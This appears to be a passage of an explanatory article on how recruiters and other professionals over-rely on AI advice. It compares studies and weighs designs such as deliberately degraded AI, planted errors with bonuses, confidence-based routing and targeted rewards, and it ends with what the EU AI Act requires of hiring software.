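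A University of Washington experiment found people much more compliant. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, in four rounds. They had no AI in the first round, then saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. They followed the biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, attributes the figure to recruiters, but Surati and colleagues point out that the experiment included no human-resources professionals.

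The design also made the advice easy to accept. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who followed a biased recommendation didn't have to pass over a better candidate, and the bias would show only as a pattern across several choices. The 90% is good evidence that bias can get past a human reviewer unnoticed. It is much weaker evidence on whether people would accept a recommendation that the candidate's own file contradicts, and the researchers varied the AI's bias, not its accuracy.

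The European professionals had more grounds for disagreeing with the AI. Their applicants differed in age, education, income and interview results, and the professionals had stated their own preferences before seeing any advice. They had also read that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants asked for guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

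### What recruiters say about their own work

Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 recruiters in late 2025. All of them used generative AI, and most felt in control of their hiring decisions. The recruiters also described other demands on their attention.

One pressure on recruiters is the volume of applications. Applicants use AI to apply for more jobs, including jobs they are plainly unsuited to, and to rewrite their résumés to match each advertisement. Recruiters respond with AI filters. Several no longer trust well-written applications, and one treats an exact match with the job description as a "yellow flag", so some rely instead on "gut instinct", "vibe checks" or whether a person would suit the team.

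In Dell'Acqua's theory, a recruiter who doesn't rely on the AI reads the application and gets the right answer, but without the AI, some overloaded recruiters would go on a hunch. Overload also raises C, which represents what a recruiter gives up to read an application, because every minute spent on one applicant is taken from hundreds of others. In the simplest version of his model, a more accurate AI improves joint decisions when C is high, so overloaded recruiters are the most likely to benefit from it.

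Recruiters also lose control when they use AI for tasks in which they don't think of it as deciding anything, such as writing job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, or summarising what candidates said. One recruiter puts AI summaries in candidates' files for the hiring manager and says that people very rarely go back to the transcript. A director of recruitment found that staff had adopted an AI-written rubric without noticing that its seventh item covered something no interviewer had asked about. A follow rate wouldn't measure this kind of influence, because the AI hadn't recommended anyone.

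Many recruiters had little say in whether to use AI. Some companies had set a goal of using it more, and recruiters feared falling behind colleagues and competitors. This may explain why recruiters with a poor tool didn't always go back to doing the work themselves, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts they would. One recruiter did run her own searches because they found better candidates. Another, whose AI-written searches often failed, said she sometimes fixed them herself but often tried the tool again later.

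Interviews can reveal that a practice exists and how people explain it. An experiment built around recommendations would not have uncovered the seventh item on the rubric. But 22 interviews can't show how common such lapses are. Surati and colleagues wrote to 560 people on LinkedIn, of whom 19 took part, and found the other three through personal contacts and referrals. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to talk.

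The interviews also can't show whether decisions got worse. One recruiter blamed AI for higher staff turnover, and junior recruiters worried about becoming unable to work without it, but nobody measured turnover or skill. The recruiters used different tools for different tasks, so their accounts can't separate the effect of a tool's accuracy from the effects of everything else about their jobs.

### Two successes outside hiring

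A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. In the *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* experiment, 66 law students checked debt cases against seven legal requirements. Students with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate than those without it. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The table shows the five requirements on which unaided students made the most mistakes.

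| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students' lead over the AI alone is small, and the researchers haven't shown that it is more than chance. But these students at least matched their AI, while Dell'Acqua's recruiters fell about 11 points short of the 85% accurate AI. The students caught most of their AI's mistakes, although they accepted some wrong advice on cases that unaided students got right.

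The form of the advice probably explains the difference. The assistant answered one narrow question at a time, quoting the passage it relied on and linking to the page. A student could check a payment date in seconds, and the check usually settled the question. In Dell'Acqua's model, this lowers C and means that reading almost always gives the right answer. Recruiters judging mathematical ability from someone's education had no such page to check.

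Experience can't explain the difference, because the students were new to this work and Dell'Acqua's recruiters weren't new to theirs. The students had 80 minutes of training and a checklist, which may have helped them use the assistant well. But the unaided students had both too, so the training and checklist don't explain the gain over that group. The researchers tested only one version of the assistant in one four-hour session, so the study doesn't show how people would behave with a more accurate one or after months of use.

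Breast cancer screening in Sweden relied on a different feature, the division of labour. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, AI software first scored the mammograms in one group for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists with the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with the AI, a difference that chance could explain. In interim results, the AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

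In the laboratory experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions badly misled even very experienced radiologists. The same may have happened to some radiologists in the Swedish trial, particularly with mammograms the software had scored as low risk, but if so, the benefit of the AI's help outweighed the harm. The trial's arrangement also doesn't depend on a radiologist staying equally alert for every mammogram, because it sends the second reader to the cases where a missed cancer is most likely.

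The trial used one AI system, so it can't show whether radiologists would look less carefully with a more accurate one. It also can't separate the benefit of having a second reader check the highest-risk cases from the benefit of showing radiologists what the software had found.

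## Using imperfect AI or planted errors to keep people checking

Dell'Acqua ends his paper by suggesting that employers may need lower-quality AI to get the best decisions from a person and an AI together, depending on the person's effort, learning and skills. He prefers "custom AI", his term for software tailored to keep its users engaged, and thinks it would suit skilled workers best because their attention is more valuable. But he doesn't describe or test such a system.

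The HBS AI Institute draws the lesson that firms should design AI around how people respond to it. That fits the idea of "custom AI", but it leaves out Dell'Acqua's statement about lower-quality AI, which he makes in both his abstract and his conclusion.

He compares the idea to auditioning orchestra musicians behind a screen and removing names from CVs. Both withhold a detail that can mislead the person judging. Adding errors to an AI is different because it gives the recruiter false advice about what she is judging.

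### The argument for a degraded AI

An employer would have good reason to use a degraded AI if four things were true:

1. People check more when the AI is worse.
2. The extra checking catches errors.
3. The additional errors they catch outnumber the errors the employer added.
4. The employer can't just let the better AI decide.

There is some evidence that people check more when the AI is less accurate. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75% accurate AI than with the 85% accurate one, although they opened about as many sections of each application. Other experiments give less support. In a flight simulator study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught a similar share of the software's failures whether it was consistently good or consistently mediocre. In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed two AIs of different accuracy equally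 often.

Whether checking catches errors depends on the task. The law students with an AI assistant could look up the answer, but the recruiters had no source that conclusive, and without AI they were wrong 28% of the time. The conclusion that they caught nearly all the mistakes made by the 75% accurate AI holds only if the published follow rate is right.

The third condition is hard to meet. With the 85% AI, recruiters rejected about 22% of its right advice and caught about 52% of its wrong advice, for a joint accuracy of 74%. If their employer changed 10 of every 100 recommendations from right to wrong, and recruiters still rejected 22% of right advice, they would have to catch 62% of wrong advice just to stay at 74%.

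Recruiters also have to get better at telling right advice from wrong, not just reject more advice overall. With the weaker AI, rejecting one more percentage point of the right advice cancels out the benefit of catching three more percentage points of the wrong advice.

Recruiters may make one more right decision per 100 applications with the 75% AI, but they also spend 11 extra seconds on each application. At the average hourly rate, that extra time costs the employer about $13 per 100 applications.

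The argument for using a less accurate AI is weakest when the alternative is to let an AI decide alone. If recruiters still rejected 22% of the correct advice from the 75% accurate AI but caught all of its mistakes, they would be right 83.5% of the time, which is less often than the 85% accurate AI on its own. Using the less accurate AI therefore makes sense only if a person has to decide every case, perhaps because she has information the software lacks or because the law requires it.

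The legal reason for keeping recruiters checking can conflict with the aim of deciding well. A recruiter who disputes a poor AI's recommendations may look more meaningfully involved than one who accepts good recommendations, even if she makes worse decisions.

### The cost to applicants

Even if joint accuracy stayed at 74%, planting errors would change which applicants recruiters misjudge. For ten in every 100 applicants, the employer would deliberately make the AI's advice wrong. Recruiters would misjudge about four of those ten, up from about two with the original AI. Of the 15 applicants whose advice was already wrong, they would misjudge between five and six instead of seven.

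Among 10,000 applicants, that is about 160 extra mistakes in the group for whom the employer planted wrong recommendations. Some of these applicants get an interview they shouldn't have, and others miss one they deserved. Those who miss a deserved interview have a stronger complaint than applicants the software misjudged by accident, because the employer had the right recommendation and replaced it with a wrong one.

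An employer that adds errors to the AI's output can at least record each change, and could then review every case in which a recruiter accepted altered advice. This would prevent most of the harm and make the degraded AI close to a system of planted errors.

### Four designs that differ in where the errors are

"Imperfect AI" can mean several things, with different effects on recruiters and applicants:

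| Design | What the employer changes | What the recruiter knows about the errors | Effect on real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy everywhere | Adds wrong advice to cases of every kind | That there are more of them | Some get wrong advice in place of right advice |
| Blurred advice | Replaces exact scores with broad bands | Less than the exact scores would tell her | Their advice is vaguer but still correct on average |
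| Predictably weak AI | Confines the errors to a known kind of case | Where to look for them | They gain if the recruiter does better than the AI on those cases |
| Planted errors | Adds wrong advice to cases whose answers it knows | That some exist, but not which cases they are | None, if the employer corrects the errors in time |

Blurring has little to recommend it on the evidence from fact-checking, where Agarwal and colleagues found that vaguer estimates didn't make people work harder.

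Knowledge at Wharton recommends using an AI that is weak in predictable ways. This is more promising because people can check only the cases where it is likely to fail.

For example, imagine two AIs that each judge 85 of 100 applicants correctly. The first makes its 15 mistakes at random. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time when she reads an application can't improve on that AI, so she does best by accepting all its recommendations. The second is always right about 70 of the applicants but right about only half of the other 30, who all have foreign qualifications. If she reads only those 30 applications and judges them herself, she gets about 22 right, which raises joint accuracy to about 92%.

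This assumes that she judges foreign qualifications as well as she judges everything else, which may be optimistic. But the employer could get the benefit without making the AI worse, by finding out where the AI is weak and withholding its advice on those cases.

People may also find targeted checking less frustrating than checking everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants were more positive about looking for the AI's typical mistakes and making sure borderline cases were graded fairly. The study used small workshops and didn't measure how many errors each approach caught.

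### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to avoid the steeply rising cost of paying for correct decisions. The employer plants errors in a small, random share of tasks and pays the worker a bonus for each of these tasks she answers correctly. She knows the planting rate and the bonus, but not which tasks contain planted errors.

She chooses how hard to work before she knows whether a task is planted. If money is worth the same to her however much she already has, her best effort, e, satisfies

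planting rate × bonus × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q(e) is her chance of catching an error and c(e) is what the effort costs her. The dashes mean the change from a little more effort, so she works until the extra effort costs as much as it adds to her expected bonus. In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and the formula becomes

effort = planting rate × bonus

If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10 for each one she catches, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. She catches half of the planted errors and half of the AI's own. The employer therefore pays the bonus on 2.5% of tasks, or 0.25 per task on average. This cost doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, r, so it stays the same however good the AI becomes. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, getting the same effort from a bonus for every right decision would cost almost 50 per task.

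The employer can plant errors less often and pay a larger bonus. Planting errors in 1% of tasks with a bonus of 50 produces the same effort, for the same average pay, as planting them in 10% with a bonus of 5. Rarer planting wastes less of the worker's time on cases the employer has already settled. But it also makes her pay less predictable, so a worker who dislikes risk would need to be paid more.

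The evidence for the scheme so far is theoretical. Yin and colleagues tested it in simulations based on survey and protein data, and the simulated workers responded to the bonus exactly as the formula predicts.

### Problems with planted errors in hiring

The scheme as described would fail for a decision with only two options. If the advice on a planted case is wrong, the opposite decision is right, so a recruiter could collect every bonus by overriding all the advice without reading any applications. At the rates above, she would earn 0.5 per application this way, compared with 0.25 by checking. Yin and colleagues' model excludes this strategy because it assumes that a worker changes an answer only after finding an error.

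The employer can fix this by also including known cases in which the AI's advice is right, and paying for correct answers on those too. Suppose 5% of applications are planted errors, another 5% are known cases with right advice, and the bonus is 10 on both. Accepting all the advice or overriding all of it earns the recruiter an average of 0.5 per application. Checking with an effort of 0.5 earns 0.75, or 0.625 after subtracting 0.125 for her effort, so it is her best choice. The employer pays three times as much as before, but far less than it would with a bonus for every right decision.

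Recruiters may also learn to recognise planted errors. If they do, they will collect the bonus and ignore the AI's real mistakes. An employer who plants errors by altering the AI's output has to make them look like mistakes the AI would make. The employer can also reuse real mistakes that somebody corrected in the past. Yin and colleagues think these are harder to recognise, since the only way to identify one is to check the answer.

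However, a collection of old mistakes is also biased, because it contains only the errors that somebody noticed. It may therefore train recruiters to find the easy ones. In hiring, the collection would also be small, because employers rarely discover that they rejected a good applicant. Planted errors would work better for facts that someone can check, such as whether an applicant holds a required licence, than for predictions about who will do a job well.

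Planted errors also make the AI seem less reliable than it is. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and the employer plants errors in 5% of cases, the recruiter sees wrong advice in almost 6% of cases, and about five-sixths of those errors are planted. She might reasonably conclude that the AI is poor and start overriding its correct advice, which was already the main source of mistakes among recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI.

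Telling the recruiter about the planted errors should reduce this problem, which the payment scheme requires anyway. The employer can also tell her after each planted case that the error was deliberate, and report the AI's real error rate separately. If the employer keeps the practice secret, recruiters who discover it may stop believing anything they hear about the software.

A planted error must never determine a real applicant's outcome. The safest method is to use fictional applications or ones the employer has already decided. If the employer alters the AI's advice about a current applicant, it has to delay the decision until it has restored the original advice and someone has reviewed the case again.

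### Airport screening and training with failures

Airports already use a form of planted error called *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, she sees a message that the threat was fictional and can then check the real bag. She also gets a message if she misses it. This gives screeners regular practice and feedback, and managers can use the results to see how well each person is doing.

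Fictional threats should help because they make targets more common, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), make the result less encouraging for hiring. When targets were common, people became more willing to report one but no better at telling a target from a harmless object, so they missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms.

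That trade is acceptable at an airport, because a false alarm delays a passenger by only a few minutes while someone searches the bag. For a recruiter, a false alarm means overturning a correct recommendation. If planted errors affect recruiters the same way, recruiters will catch more of the AI's mistakes but also reject more of its good advice. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the share of wrong advice they catch would have to rise by nearly six percentage points to offset each percentage-point rise in the share of right advice they reject.

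The 2007 experiments also suggest a way to use fewer planted cases. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards, when they had no feedback. An employer could similarly run a short practice session before each shift, without using live applications.

None of this directly shows that threat image projection helps screeners catch real bombs. Real bombs are so rare that an airport can't compare detection rates with and without the system.

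Planted errors can also be used in training, before the work starts. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people supervised a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify the software's advice, but still not all of it.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters had a little of this training, but they would have seen only one or two of the AI's mistakes on average in their eight practice applications with it. A repeat of his experiment could easily include a longer practice session with more mistakes, which would put no applicants at risk.

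### Automating the confident cases and showing evidence

Other designs are meant to improve decisions without adding errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested two such designs on fact-checking. People and an AI judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. On average, five or six people judged each sentence.

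| Who judges the sentences | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| The majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI when confident, and the majority of people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People judged only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, about 15% of the total. On those, people's majority answer was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The gap arose because the AI did much worse than usual on these sentences, while people did no better than usual. To copy the design exactly, an employer would need several recruiters per application, though they would have far fewer applications to read.

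The further gain to 91.3% came from showing people the AI's search results and quotations without its verdict. The 91.3% figure implies that people judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly. When people also saw the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied too much on the AI. A hiring tool could similarly show the parts of a CV relevant to each requirement, without a score or recommendation.

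Showing evidence helped people at first but stopped helping as they became more practised, and versions that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. An employer would have to keep testing such a tool after introducing it.

These designs address Dell'Acqua's worry more directly than a degraded AI does. Recruiters see only the cases where their judgement is likely to matter, so they don't have to stay alert through hundreds of correct recommendations. The main risk is that the AI will be wrong in cases where its confidence is high, since nobody checks those. An employer could measure that risk by sending a small random sample of the high-confidence cases to a recruiter.

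### Asking for the person's judgement first

Another design hides the advice until the recruiter has made an initial decision. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. It should also make her read the application, because she has no other basis for that decision.

But answering before seeing the AI's advice can lead people to defend their first answer. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study and the participants in Almog's all answered first, and both groups rejected correct advice too often. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI already had that problem, so judging first could make their decisions worse. It also uses up most of the time the software might save.

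Having the recruiter judge before she sees the AI's assessment makes more sense when she has information of her own, for example from talking to the applicant. Her first answer then reflects what she knows before the AI can influence it. An employer could combine the two judgements by a fixed rule instead of asking her to reconsider.

### Rewarding people for deciding themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested whether different rewards would stop people from relying on an AI too much. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify what was in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants could accept the AI's label or choose one of 16 labels themselves. They could also see the AI's confidence level for its label.

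There were three groups of 60 people. The first group earned a flat reward for each right answer. The second earned less for a right answer but got a bonus if they had chosen the label themselves. The third could earn a larger bonus, but only when the AI was unsure.

| | Flat reward | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accepting a right label | 6p | 3p | 3p |
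| Reward for choosing a right label herself | 6p | 6p | 9p if the AI was unsure, otherwise 3p |
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's label. But many of those with a bonus on every photograph chose to answer themselves and then gave the AI's label anyway. Some said they did this for the money. A low follow rate can therefore result from the pay scheme rather than from careful thinking.

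The targeted bonus did better, and its gains came where people usually beat the AI. But the evidence for higher accuracy is weaker than it looks. Holstein and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the differences in overall accuracy, but these differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small for an ordinary test to distinguish from chance with 60 people in each group.

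People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and found the task more demanding. Multiplying the averages suggests they got about 15.4 photographs right in five minutes, compared with 16.3 for those with the flat reward. An employer with a fixed pile of applications might accept the slower pace for slightly better decisions, while one with too many applications to get through might prefer the flat reward.

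Unlike planted errors, a targeted bonus doesn't require false advice. But the employer has to learn the right answer for real cases before it can pay, which is difficult in hiring. The bonus also requires an AI whose stated confidence is reliable.

### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act sets rules on both accuracy and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. These can include hiring software, such as the automated job-matching and ranking tools listed on the European Commission's *Employment* page. Keeping a recruiter in the process doesn't by itself take a tool out of the high-risk category, according to the draft Commission guidelines described in McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

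The rules don't apply to hiring software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The reasons given in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), are delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will supervise the rules. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

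The Act doesn't require the most accurate AI possible. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a duty to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout the system's life. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. An AI that is 75% accurate could be lawful if that level is appropriate for the job and the provider states the figure.

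Deliberately adding errors is harder to defend. The same article requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people. A provider that had an 85% accurate version and sold a 75% accurate one would have to explain why the lower level was appropriate. Alternating between high and low accuracy kept people more alert in the flight simulator, but it would also conflict with the duty to perform consistently.

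The provider's best defence would be that the degraded AI improves oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider would therefore need evidence that recruiters make fewer harmful decisions with the degraded AI, and an experiment in which the difference in correct decisions has a p-value of 0.52 doesn't provide that evidence.

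Secretly making a screener less accurate would be even harder to justify, because Article 14 says the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations. They can't do that if the provider has hidden some of the errors it added.

Planted errors fit the Act better, as long as they never affect a real applicant. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the employer to carry out. One such measure could be to have recruiters practice on cases with known answers.

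An employer should check the instructions before planting errors in software it has bought. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers must use a high-risk system as its instructions direct and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell applicants when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about them.

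Rejected applicants may also be able to ask for an explanation. *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision, for people whose health, safety or fundamental rights the decision has harmed. If a recruiter rejected someone because of an error planted to keep recruiters alert, the employer would have to include that in its explanation.
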